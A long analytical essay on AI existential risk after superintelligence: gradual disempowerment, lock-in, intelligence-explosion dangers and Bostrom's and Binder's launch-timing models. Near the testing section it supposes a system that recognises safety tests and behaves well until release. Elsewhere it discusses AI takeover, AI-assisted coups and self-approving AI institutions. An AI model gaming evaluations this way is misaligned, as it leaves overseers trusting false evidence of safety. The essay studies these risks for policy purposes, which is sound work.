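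Thorstad accepts that even a small chance of a large, permanent fall in risk could make reducing the risk astronomically valuable. The fall has to be permanent, because the future is worth far less if the risk flares up again every few centuries. Thorstad also thinks the prior probability of such a fall is very low, perhaps below one in a million, because few quantities rise for a while, drop almost to zero and stay there forever. Supporters therefore need to give reasons to expect such a fall, not just show that it is possible.

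That starting probability looks too low. Existential risk must have been low for most of human history, or people would probably not be here. Anyone who thinks it is high now therefore believes it jumped, and a later fall isn't obviously much less plausible than risk staying high forever. Thorstad's defenders answer that risk might also oscillate or drift, and that large changes may be rare, so the present level could last. With so many possible patterns, the general shape of the risk curve gives little guidance, and the particular technologies matter more.

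Shulman's averaging argument gives people a strong reason to work on getting through the transition, because the future beyond it could be long, but no reason to schedule an end to oversight. If there is an even chance that the later risk stays at 20% a century, rules that expire with the transition have an even chance of expiring while the danger continues. Survival would gradually provide evidence that the risk is low. People who began with even odds between 0.1% and 20% a century, and then survived ten centuries, could be about 90% confident that the lower figure was right. That is too long to help legislators much, and even then a risk of 0.1% a century would be hard to distinguish from a risk of 1%.

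### Counting risk per transition

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt thinks that measuring risk per century makes the drop in risk look stranger than it is. Cotton-Barratt applies the distinction between state risk and step risk to the timing of the danger, using the example of a sailor who might fall off a boat. The sailor could slip at any moment, which is a state risk, or could fall in while putting up the sail, which is a step risk that ends once the sail is up.

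Suppose that putting up the sail carries a 50% chance of falling in, that nothing else is dangerous, and that nobody knows when the crew will try. Cotton-Barratt estimates the timing with Laplace's law of succession, a rule for estimating the chance of something that has not happened so far. If one century has passed without an attempt, the rule gives a one-in-three chance of an attempt in the next century. If N more centuries pass without one, the chance for the century after that is 1/(3 + N). The chance of falling in during the coming century is then about 17%, and the chance that the accident happens in the hundredth century from now is still about 0.01%.

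The example assumes only one dangerous event, with a 50% chance of complete safety afterwards. Viewed century by century, however, the risk seems to fade slowly, and nobody can name the date when it becomes negligible. Thorstad's demand for a steep drop by a particular century would therefore miss that the danger is confined to one event. The example also counts against oversight with a fixed expiry date, which could lapse before anyone has tried to build superintelligence.

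A critic in the same exchange objected that the comparison assumes the danger will fall once superintelligence exists. Societies are always changing, and calling the arrival of superintelligence a transition doesn't show that the danger ends with it. The invention of nuclear weapons was a transition too, but it left a permanent risk that rises and falls with relations between states. The critic saw no reason why later inventions should be different.

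Cotton-Barratt agreed about nuclear weapons but thought that most AI risk belongs to the transition. The comparison with the sail was meant to show how to frame the question, and other arguments would have to show that the risk falls. Cotton-Barratt argued that if people can't reach any arrangement of society that keeps the risk very low, the future will probably not be very long. If they can, they will make serious efforts to find one and have a reasonable chance of succeeding. The critic asked why people could not settle at a middling level of risk, such as 1%. Cotton-Barratt conceded that they might, and that the future would then be shorter, but held that decisions should depend on whether people have any real chance of reaching the safer arrangement.

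That answer is useful to someone deciding whether to work on AI safety, because a modest chance of a very long future can justify the effort. It is less useful to a legislator deciding whether inspections can stop. A risk of 1% a century would still justify some permanent oversight, even if most of the risk over the next thousand years had already passed.

The nuclear comparison is strongest if alignment is a continuing task. *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, a forum post, cites an argument by Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung that aligning AI may be a long and messy process, more like curing all disease than curing polio. If people replaced their AI systems once a year, and each replacement had a 0.1% chance of going catastrophically wrong, the risk would be about 9.5% a century. To lower the risk to 0.1% a century, they would have to cut the chance per replacement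 to about 0.001%. Aligning the first systems would not end the danger unless those systems could make their successors that reliable.

### What aligned AI would have to do

In *Charting the precipice*, a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, Bernard (2023) breaks the argument from AI into 18 premises that it may need. Bernard sets no figure for how long the perils may last or how low the later risk must be, but does say that other dangers must not be great enough to kill everyone before aligned AI arrives. Bernard also distinguishes reducing those dangers from virtually eliminating them, and suggests that the latter might require unreasonably advanced AI.

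Five of the premises concern the fall in risk itself:

- Aligned AI is capable enough to deal with the other existential risks.
- It also stops anyone from later deploying misaligned AI.
- It stays aligned indefinitely, despite interference and gradual changes in its aims.
- Nobody with destructive or selfish aims controls AI that faithfully follows its developers' wishes.
- No unknown danger appears that people and their AI systems fail to handle.

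Each could fail. In biology, for instance, attack might be so much easier than defence that AI could keep people safe only by watching everyone closely, which people might refuse to accept. Wars between great powers might be harder to prevent than natural disasters, and AI could make them more likely by speeding up arms races. Rethink Priorities also asks what freedoms people would have to give up for protection from misaligned AI, and at what point they would be giving up too much.

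Bernard concludes that anyone relying on the whole argument should expect to be acting on a probability below 1%. If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 75% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 0.56%. At 50% each, it would be 0.00038%. Bernard offers these figures as an illustration and warns that multiplying the probabilities of many premises can mislead, because the premises may be unnecessary or correlated. For example, an AI capable enough to stop engineered pandemics would probably also be good at stopping misaligned AI.

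The figure of less than 1% also covers more than whether the risk will fall. Bernard is assessing the claim that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly valuable, so several of the 18 premises are about the moral importance of future people, animals and digital minds. A legislator deciding how long to keep inspectors in AI laboratories can leave those aside. If only the five premises about the fall mattered, and they were independent, the chance that all were true would be 24% if each were 75% likely and 59% if each were 90% likely. It would be higher if they tended to be true together. These figures depend entirely on the starting guesses, but they show that someone can reject Bernard's full argument and still think the risk is fairly likely to fall.

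Even if risk fell in this way, the world would still need oversight. In Shulman's account, the risk stays low because AI systems continue to enforce agreements and block dangerous projects. Human inspectors might be able to leave after the transition, but only because AI systems would be doing their work permanently.

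## Dangers that could remain or arise afterwards

AI systems that permanently did the inspectors' work could follow their instructions perfectly and still leave most people worse off. A dictator could use obedient systems as effectively as anyone else. Millions of obedient systems, each serving its owner well, could also together push a society in a direction none of the owners wanted. Such outcomes could count as existential catastrophes if they were permanent.

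### Losing influence without a takeover

People could gradually lose control of their societies even if no AI system tries to seize it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the systems can't run without people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more than deliberate steering but is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

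AI could remove the economy's need for people in stages. A firm that lets AI make its decisions can act faster and more cheaply than one that waits for human approval, so cautious firms lose business. Workers then lose their wages, which have made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century. Consumer spending is about 70% of US GDP, but households without wages have less to spend, so firms gain less by making what households want. The process can start before AI can do a job. If people expect machines to replace translators, fewer will train for the job, and employers will come to depend on the machines sooner.

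In the same way, governments could come to depend less on people. If AI companies pay most of the taxes, a government has less reason to keep its citizens educated and productive. If machines do the policing, no officer can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. If AI drafts and interprets the laws, they may become too complicated for people to use without AI. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income from oil or similar sources and tend to answer less to their citizens. The comparison also suggests that a country's starting point matters, since Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. But Norway's government still needs Norwegian workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and a fully automated state would not.

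Culture has had a similar safeguard, since an ideology that ruined everyone who held it would run out of followers. If AI systems write, recommend and pass on most of what people read, such an ideology could keep spreading no matter how much it harmed the people who believed it.

If AI takes people's wages, the state could correct for this by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the state for their living when the state no longer depended on them, so the payments would last only as long as the state was willing to make them. *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* argues more generally that using one system to correct another looks reasonable in each case, but the declining need for people weakens all the systems at once.

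Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but lose their influence. If the economy grew a hundredfold while the human share of it fell to 2%, people would be twice as rich as before but have almost no influence over it. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Aligning each AI system with its user would not prevent either outcome, since every system could do what it was told while the economy as a whole drifted away from serving people.

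### Would people let it happen?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. The argument for gradual disempowerment therefore shows that power could become concentrated in a few people, but not that everyone would lose it. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and a group that small could probably agree to stop. The post's guess is that, if developers solve alignment, the disempowerment of all humans is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

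Ownership has not always kept people in power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Those entrepreneurs were human, so the example is better evidence that particular owners can lose power than that all people could. The objection seems right that owners would be left in charge, but a world permanently run by a few hundred of them would still be a catastrophe for the other eight billion people.

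Others think the danger is much greater, though nobody has data that could settle the disagreement. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats gradual disempowerment as the baseline outcome even if developers succeed in aligning AI with its users, because people would keep handing over power voluntarily. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AGI in a way that leads to extinction, most probably in the 2030s.

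Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit et al. and Kasirzadeh describe only the feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios, society slides towards disaster with no meaningful opposition, although people have often resisted new technology or changed its course. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it.

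Kulveit and colleagues would answer that anyone who refuses to delegate to AI loses out to someone who does. The disagreement is about whether people who resist can hold out against competitors. They have the best chance while others still need them, just as a strike works because the employer can't do without the strikers. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo, describes a further obstacle: people who delegate their work to AI lose the skills they would need to take it back. Resistance would therefore have to come early, possibly before most people had noticed any harm.

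Early resistance to superintelligence could also be dangerous. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people cause by expecting superintelligence, much as depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Strikes, unrest or a war over AI could come before or during the transition, even if the technology arrived later or never worked as people feared.

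### A century of progress in a decade

Many other later dangers depend on how fast new technology appears once AI can do research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think that a century's worth of technological progress within a decade is more likely than not. That decade would begin soon after AI's total research effort matched that of all human researchers, so it could last well past the end of the transition.

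The estimate compares the research effort this would take with the effort AI could supply. In the model, which comes from growth economics, A is the level of technology and S is total research effort. Technology then grows each year at a rate proportional to

S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4.

The exponent of 0.75 accounts for diminishing returns to parallel labour, and dividing by A^2.4 accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Human research effort has grown by about 4% a year, which in this model sustains technological growth of 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year.

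To make technology grow ten times as fast, research effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It must then grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, because the easy ideas also run out ten times as fast. Over ten years, that growth multiplies effort by another 29, for a total increase of about 620-fold.

AI could supply far more than that. At early-2025 rates, better software let companies run about ten times as many copies of an equally capable model each year, and the stock of chips for running them grew about 2.5-fold. Together, these increased the number of copies companies could run about 25-fold a year. In a cautious scenario, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that training runs stop growing, that AI does not speed up its own improvement and that the other trends slow down. That leaves fivefold growth a year, or nearly a ten-million-fold increase over ten years.

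The argument is weakest on experiments, because a laboratory can't grow ten-million-fold. If physical inputs have a weight of 30% in research, roughly in line with US spending data, and do not grow at all, the required increase in thinking rises from 620-fold to about 7,400-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for 10,000-fold, which is still only a thousandth of the increase in the cautious scenario.

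The conclusion is less secure under a different model, described in a footnote, in which extra researchers contribute less and less because more of the remaining steps have to happen one after another. In that model, the same ten-million-fold increase raises technological growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, not far above the 15% needed, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much research people or machines can do in parallel, which nobody has measured at anything like this scale. A century's worth of progress on average could also mean several centuries' worth in mathematics and computing and very little in medicine.

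At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and the people handling it would not have thought or negotiated any faster.

### New weapons, new minds and new territory

Besides AI takeover, the paper lists about a dozen challenges that such a decade could bring, some of which involve weapons. By its estimate, one insect-sized armed drone for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar, so someone could build and hide them all in one place. If automated factories made the world's industry a thousand times larger, countries could also build far more nuclear warheads, and a war that humanity might survive today could then kill everyone. New technology can also protect people, but weapons that countries or groups keep after the transition would be a continuing state risk.

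Obedient AI could also concentrate power, since a leader with an automated army and civil service would need almost nobody's cooperation. This danger differs from one developer gaining a decisive lead over its rivals, because it could arise in a country with no technological lead.

Society may also have to decide what it owes to digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have experiences or interests. Nobody knows how to tell whether an AI system is conscious, and mistakes in either direction could be enormous. People might create billions of beings that suffer and treat them as property. Or they might give each copy of an AI system a vote, and a system that copied itself ten billion times would then outvote humanity. Companies have a financial stake in the answer and could train their systems to deny having any interests.

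The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so whoever first builds industry in space could become far richer than everyone else without attacking anyone. The first to settle other star systems might keep them indefinitely. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a settled star system would probably be easy to defend, because attackers would have to cross vast distances.

### How lock-in could work

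A temporary advantage becomes much more serious if its holder can make it permanent. Lock-in means that a state of affairs, such as a set of rulers or values, has become practically irreversible. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make extreme lock-in possible, because institutions run by AGI could competently pursue the same values for millions of years or more.

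Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes one way rulers could make their regime's aims last. They train an AI system to uphold a constitution, put it in charge of the police and armed forces, and store copies in several places. As later versions learn and change, the rulers reload the original to check that those versions still hold its aims. Past regimes changed partly because rulers died and their successors wanted something else, but this system need not die and could approve its own successors.

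The same method could enforce the permanent treaties that Shulman hopes for. But a world that can't return to danger may also be unable to correct its mistakes, which is one reason Forethought's *Better Futures* series discusses explicitly temporary commitments.

A government could gain permanent control in stages. If it was secure for ten years, it could use them to secure another twenty, and then use those to gain forty more. A Forethought essay calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and the point of no return could come well before anyone had the technology for permanent rule. The essay estimates that events this century will determine about a third of the variance in how good the future is, and that most of this third will have nothing to do with extinction or AI takeover. This is one philosopher's judgement, and it is unusual in giving the later harms more weight than takeover.

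Lock-in requires AI whose aims stay fixed through centuries of maintenance. If alignment needs continual repair, as Friederich and Dung argue, lock-in will be harder to achieve, but misaligned AI will be a bigger danger.

### Which problems can wait for superintelligence

A superintelligence able to run such institutions could presumably also help people avoid these harms, which suggests concentrating on alignment now and leaving the other problems until later. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. They think a problem can't wait if it arises before aligned superintelligence can help with it, if the opportunity to act ends before then, or if early choices set precedents that later ones will follow.

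Atomically precise manufacturing, which would build objects by guiding individual molecules into place, could produce new medicines and new weapons. Preparing for it can mostly wait because it will probably arrive late in the burst of new technology, when superintelligence could already advise on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse identify no closing opportunity to control it and no precedent that governments are setting now. They still want a few people to study it, which is sensible because preparation could not wait if the technology arrived early.

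A deal between the United States and China to share power after superintelligence has to be made while neither knows which of them will build it first. Suppose that each has an even chance of winning everything, and that each values a share of the world's resources by its square root, so that half is worth 0.71 of the whole. Agreeing to an equal split is then worth 0.71 to each, while racing for everything is worth 0.5 on average. Once one side has won, keeping everything is worth 1 to it and sharing is worth 0.71, so it has no reason to sign. A deal made in time would also have to bind the winner afterwards, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard.

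Power grabs within a country also can't be left for a later superintelligence to fix, because they could happen before it exists. An AI system can take over a government more easily with help from people who already hold some power, so a human coup with AI assistance could succeed before AI is capable enough to take over alone. The coup's leaders would then control any later superintelligence, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

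Gradual disempowerment is harder to classify. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving it until later, because people will understand a slow problem much better once it has begun and will have powerful AI to help them. That works only if they notice the problem while they still have some leverage. In the example above, where people become twice as rich and keep 2% of the economy, they might not object until they had lost the power to change anything. Detailed remedies can probably wait, but there is a strong case for measuring human influence now and protecting the legal rights that people would later need.

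### Spread out or settled early

All these dangers count against the claim that most of the risk lies in the transition if one dates a catastrophe by when it happens, but they may not if one dates it by when it becomes unavoidable. Someone who breathes asbestos dust at 20 may fall ill at 60, but a mask could have prevented the illness only at 20.

The hazard rate counts a catastrophe when it happens, even if earlier choices caused it. Suppose the transition carries a 10% risk of immediate catastrophe and, if the world survives, there is a 20% risk of ruin over the following century. The later risk adds 18 percentage points, for a total of 28, so only 36% of the risk falls within the transition. If choices made during the transition settled all the later outcomes, good oversight then could affect all 28 points. If they settled half, it could affect 19 points, or 68% of the total. These figures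 are invented, but they show how someone could accept that most of the harm comes later and still want most of the effort to go into the transition.

Bostrom made a similar point in 2002 about the slow erosion of human values. Kulveit and colleagues quote his warning that "near-term choices may determine whether we will go down a track" that leads to such erosion. In Thorstad's model, a high later risk makes surviving the transition worth less if nobody can change that risk, but it makes careful choices during the transition worth more if people can remove the risk at that stage.

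Seizures of power, claims in space and permanent AI-run constitutions probably fit the view that the transition settles what follows, because whoever is ahead then may be able to stay ahead. Weapons fit it less well, since a new government or group could decide to use them at any later time. Gradual disempowerment is harder to place. It consists of many small decisions spread over years, but the early ones, made while people still have leverage, could matter most.

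If the risk is spread out over time, countries that make different choices during the transition should become more alike afterwards, as competition pushes them the same way, and people who lose influence should sometimes win it back. If the transition settles the outcome, the early differences should persist and reversals should become rare. Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements that would help distinguish these cases, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major business decisions that AI makes, the complexity of legislation and the role of AI in courts and security forces. A country where voters could still force a ministry to take decisions back from AI would not have reached the point of no return.

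Researchers could get technical evidence sooner by testing whether an AI system's aims survive repeated retraining, and whether an old copy can reliably detect drift in a more capable successor. If both tests failed, permanent AI-run institutions would look much less likely, and so would the idea that the transition determines everything after it. The political evidence would take decades, so governments will have to choose a policy before they know which reading is right.

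On both readings, oversight aimed only at loss of control would miss these harms. A model that helped a president cancel an election would pass a test for disobedience. So would millions of systems that replaced human workers, because each was doing what its owner asked. To catch these harms, inspectors would have to examine who commands the most capable systems, what those people use them for, and whether anyone else can stop them.

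Some protections against loss of control could make the other dangers worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of merging all AGI development into a single project, which would relieve the competitive pressure to neglect safety but also give one group control of the most powerful systems in the world.

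## When waiting reduces risk and when it adds to it

Slowing down can also reduce one danger while adding to others. Waiting to launch superintelligence gives safety researchers more time to lower the step risk of the launch, but it prolongs people's exposure to other dangers, such as war, engineered pandemics and the weaker AI systems that already exist.

### A rule for when to stop waiting

Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) weighs these two effects. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) describes it as a minimal model of the tradeoff between accumulated state risk and the one-off risk of superintelligence.

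Let m be the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity first, and let p be the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe if people launch it at time t. Humanity survives until t with probability e^(−mt), and the launch then succeeds with probability 1 − p. The best launch date is the one that maximises the product

e^(−mt) × (1 − p).

Suppose safety work lowers p at a steady rate g, so that p = p₀e^(−gt), where p₀ is the risk of launching today. Waiting a little longer lowers the first factor at the rate m. It also lowers p at the rate gp, which raises the second factor by gp/(1 − p) in proportion to its size. Waiting pays as long as the gain exceeds the loss, so people should launch when

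gp/(1 − p) = m, or equivalently p = m/(m + g).

The table assumes that launching today carries a 20% risk and that safety work lowers the risk at a rate of 10% a year.

| Background hazard per year | Best wait | Risk at launch | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30 years | 1% | 96% |
| 1% | 8 years | 9% | 84% |
| 2.5% | none | 20% | 80% |

Launching today gives an 80% chance of success in every row. Waiting 30 years is the best choice if the background hazard is 0.1%, but if the hazard is 1%, the same wait lowers the chance of success to 73%.

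Ord's estimate for human-made threats other than misaligned AI, 8.6% over the century, is about 0.09% a year, which is close to the first row and suggests a long wait. But the annual risk might be well above Ord's average in the years just before superintelligence if weaker AI helps people make weapons, or if rival states come close to war over who will build superintelligence first.

The launch threshold under this rule also depends on whose risk is counted. A government that puts its own chance of destruction in a nuclear war at 1% a year would launch once the risk of launching fell to 9%, although humanity as a whole, facing a 0.1% annual chance, would do better to wait until that risk fell to 1%.

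The model assumes that a successful launch removes the background hazard. If superintelligence left that hazard unchanged, people would face it whether or not they launched, and launching early would not make them safer. The case for launching early and the case for temporary oversight therefore both depend on the premise that risk falls once superintelligence exists.

### Counting only people now alive

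In a 2026 paper, Bostrom asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people already alive. He leaves out future generations and more exotic considerations, such as whether the world is a simulation. For people now alive, the main drawback of waiting is that about 170,000 of them die every day from ordinary causes. Bostrom therefore compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

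His first calculation compares launching now with never launching. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07%, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, people can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

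The 97% figure doesn't mean that people should accept such a risk when they could wait for it to fall. Bostrom's second model includes the option to wait. It is similar to Binder's, but its background hazard is each person's own risk of death, 2.5% a year, and it also counts the years lived before launch. The table gives the best waiting times for several starting risks.

| Yearly fall in risk from safety work | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 95% risk today |
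|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom's table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has 14.3 years in the top right cell, but a commenter recalculated the value and got 31.4, which agrees with the paper's formula.

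In the model, the optimal wait is longest when the risk is high and safety work reduces it slowly but steadily. If safety work progresses quickly, it is soon done and the wait is short. If it progresses very slowly, people die waiting for small improvements, so launching at once is optimal unless the risk is extreme.

These waits are averages over people with conflicting interests. If safety progress lowers the risk by 10% a year, then by the formula, someone with 10 years to live should accept any risk below 48%. Someone with 70 years left should wait until the risk falls to 11%, which takes about five years if it is 20% today. Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

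Bostrom then makes three changes. He discounts future years by 3% a year, assumes that life after superintelligence is twice as good, and allows for people's reluctance to gamble the years they have for a chance of many more. Discounting has the largest effect. At 3%, 1,400 years are worth only about 33 years today and 40 years are worth about 18, so the highest risk worth taking, if the alternative is never to launch, drops from 97% to 44%. Doubling the quality of life raises it to 72%, and the reluctance to gamble lowers it to about 61%. Bostrom's later models include all three changes, so the 97% figure comes from an earlier, simpler version of his argument.

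### Why the best pause might come late

In the models so far, safety work progresses at a constant rate. Bostrom doubts this. Researchers now have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will work on AGI, but once AGI exists, they can study the real system, restrict it, look for its faults and use it to help with the research. He expects a burst of progress at that point, then diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems.

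He therefore divides the time before launch into the years until AGI exists and a deliberate pause between that point and full deployment. In one scenario, AGI is available immediately and would carry a 20% risk if deployed at once. The last column of this table, calculated from the formulas in his appendices, gives the approximate risk above which waiting is still worthwhile.

| Part of the pause | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end of this part | Waiting pays if risk is above |
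|---|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 13.9% | 2.5% |
| Next year | 25% | 10.5% | 9% |
| Next five years | 5% | 8.1% | 30% |
| All later years | 2% | continues to fall | 40% |

At the end of the second part, the risk is 10.5%. That was high enough to justify waiting while research was cutting the risk by 25% a year, but it is too low to justify waiting when research cuts it by only 5% a year. The best pause is therefore 1.3 years. With a starting risk of 5%, the best pause is 3.6 months, and with a starting risk of 80%, it is 6.3 years.

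Many of the recommended pauses last 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are the points where Bostrom assumed progress would slow down. The model can show that a pause should last about as long as the burst of progress, but not how long that burst will be.

The launch can still be very dangerous after the pause. If the starting risk is 50%, the best time to launch in the model is after 1.3 years, when the risk is 26%. If the starting risk is 80%, the risk at the best launch time is 32%.

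In the model, it is also better to reach AGI sooner and then pause before launching it, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI is ten years away, launching it today would carry a 20% risk, and safety work lowers that risk by 5% a year in the meantime. If nobody can change the arrival date, the best pause is 3.6 months. If people can choose the date, the best option is to build AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by nine years.

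That advice assumes that hurrying to AGI adds no risk of its own. People who fear a fast transition would disagree, because rushed developers may build a worse system and governments would have ten fewer years to prepare. Bostrom also says that the arrival date may be hard to change, and that a small change in the length of the pause probably matters more.

The best length for a pause also depends on people's risk of death during it. If AI-assisted weapons or wars doubled everyone's risk of death once AGI was close, the best pause in the 20% scenario would shrink from 1.3 years to under seven months. If medicine had already lowered people's risk of death to that of healthy 20-year-olds, the best pause would stay at 1.3 years with a 3% discount rate but grow to about five years with a 1.5% rate.

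### Letting tests decide the date

Nobody will know the exact risk when AGI arrives. Bostrom's last model starts with seven equally likely values for that risk, from 1% to 99%, and uses test results to narrow them down. Researchers run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The probability that a system fails a test equals its current risk, so one with a 20% risk passes four times out of five.

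Such tests can identify terrible systems but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Before any testing, there is a 43% chance that the system began with a risk of 80% or more. On Bostrom's schedule, the first test comes after about two months, and a pass lowers that chance to 19%. Repeated passes would bring the launch forward, and repeated failures would postpone it.

In the scenario where AGI is available immediately, a system with an initial risk of 1% is launched after 1.4 years on average, compared with 8.9 years for one with an initial risk of 99%. Testing raises the average wait from 3.9 to 5.05 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a variant where later safety work is faster, testing shortens the average wait by about two years and slightly raises the risk at launch. People are better off with testing in both cases because they wait longer for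 the riskier systems.

This is a better guide for oversight than a fixed pause if the results can change the decision and the tests show how the system will behave after release. The model assumes that a dangerous system fails in proportion to its danger, but a system that recognised the tests could behave well until its release. Passing would then be weak evidence of safety, and anyone following the model would release dangerous systems too soon.

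### What makes the pause short, and what makes it late

Bostrom's pause comes late because he assumes a burst of safety progress, and it is short mainly because he counts the ordinary deaths of people now alive. Putting his schedule of safety progress into Binder's rule separates the two assumptions. If people care only about humanity's survival and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, the best pause in the 20% scenario is about 33 years. If the hazard is 1% a year, the best pause is 1.3 years, the same as in Bostrom's model.

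Someone who cares about future generations could therefore still favour keeping a pause short, but only if waiting is very dangerous. It might be if several rivals had AGI and each feared that another would launch first. If all of them had stopped under an agreement they trusted, the danger could be much lower and a longer pause would make sense.

The burst matters just as much. If there is none and the risk falls by 5% a year throughout the pause, launching immediately is best for people now alive at any risk below about 37%. This uses Bostrom's discount rate and quality of life but leaves out the reluctance to gamble. For someone concerned only with humanity's survival, the best wait is about 46 years at a background hazard of 0.1%. Without a burst, the best waits under the two views are further apart, and neither is a short pause.

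Nobody has measured this burst, because the kind of AGI Bostrom has in mind has not been built. Results from current models offer some support. Anthropic's agents made rapid progress on a safety problem with a clear score, and its developers sharply reduced rule-breaking between two versions of Mythos. But both results involved problems that people could measure. Reducing the chance of a takeover may depend on fixing faults that nobody knows how to test for, and having the real system might help much less with those.

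A late pause also protects less of the path to superintelligence. Bostrom's model has one dangerous moment, the launch, but a company might take several risky steps before then, each with a more capable system. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that postponing a pause is worthwhile only when more capable systems make safety research more productive and the knowledge gained from pausing earlier would have lost its value. The gain must also outweigh the risks already taken and the greater danger of pausing with a more capable system.

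For example, suppose there are four steps, each with a 5% risk. If an early pause halves the risk of each step, the total risk is 9.6%. A pause before the last step leaves a total of at least 14.3%, even if it removes that step's risk completely. But if the lessons of the early pause apply only to the first step, the total is 16.4%, and the late pause could be better.

The stage at which a pause stops development matters for the same reason. Bostrom mostly describes a delay before AGI is "rolled out at scale". During such a delay, a company could still use the AGI in its own research, so safety researchers might be studying one system while the company builds a more dangerous one. A pause meant to secure the burst would have to limit internal use as well as sales.

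### The critics and Bostrom's replies

In a footnote, Bostrom allows p to stand for the expected share of people killed instead of the chance that everyone dies. One commenter uses this to attack the 97% result. Killing 97% of people for certain, so that the other 3% could live 1,400 years, would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42, which makes it an improvement under the simple model, although almost everyone would call it monstrous. The commenter adds that Bostrom's gamble is worse than this if future generations matter at all, since the surviving 3% could have descendants, whereas a failed gamble leaves nobody.

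Bostrom replied that the model shows only that taking a risk of up to 97% would raise average life expectancy, not that such a risk is acceptable. The model leaves out how the benefits are distributed, for instance. He also sees a moral difference between killing a random group of people and allowing a technology to progress, even if the average outcomes are equal. His reply answers the charge that he endorses the trade, but it doesn't justify using average life expectancy to guide policy, because it relies on moral considerations that the average leaves out.

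Critics' broader objection to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* was that people now alive want their children to have good lives and humanity to continue, and that its count of healthy years leaves out both wishes. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He said he would not endorse the paper's moral stance all things considered, but thought it could be one part of a more plausible view. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally.

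That comparison leaves out most of the views in between. A government can give far more weight to its present citizens than to future ones and still regard extinction as much worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. Even a little concern for the future changes the result. One commenter reran the second model assuming people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% starting risk and 10% progress a year, the best wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 to 1,008 years, while the risk of extinction at launch fell from about 19% to 6%.

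Other critics questioned what a successful launch would bring. The case for launching early depends on who gets the benefits, and the first model assumes that everyone gets the new medicine. If only one person in a hundred got it and everyone else lived as long as before, people would live about 54 more years on average instead of 1,400, and the highest acceptable risk would be 25% instead of 97%. Another commenter objected that the paper leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI.

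Critics also asked why medical progress should wait for superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would justify a later launch. He added that if people were safe both individually and collectively, his approach would favour a much slower and more cautious pace.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as a case for rushing and calls that position abhorrent, but the paper says it doesn't support any particular policy. Its conclusion about a late pause is easier to accept than its advice to hurry towards AGI, since someone can reject that advice and still want a pause when AGI arrives.

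### How a pause can do harm

Even if a perfect pause would help, Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a real one, or a campaign for one, could make matters worse. Four can happen although nobody pauses:

- If people ignore the warnings and no catastrophe follows, they may also ignore the next warning.
- The campaign may convince governments that AI is strategically vital, and so intensify the race.
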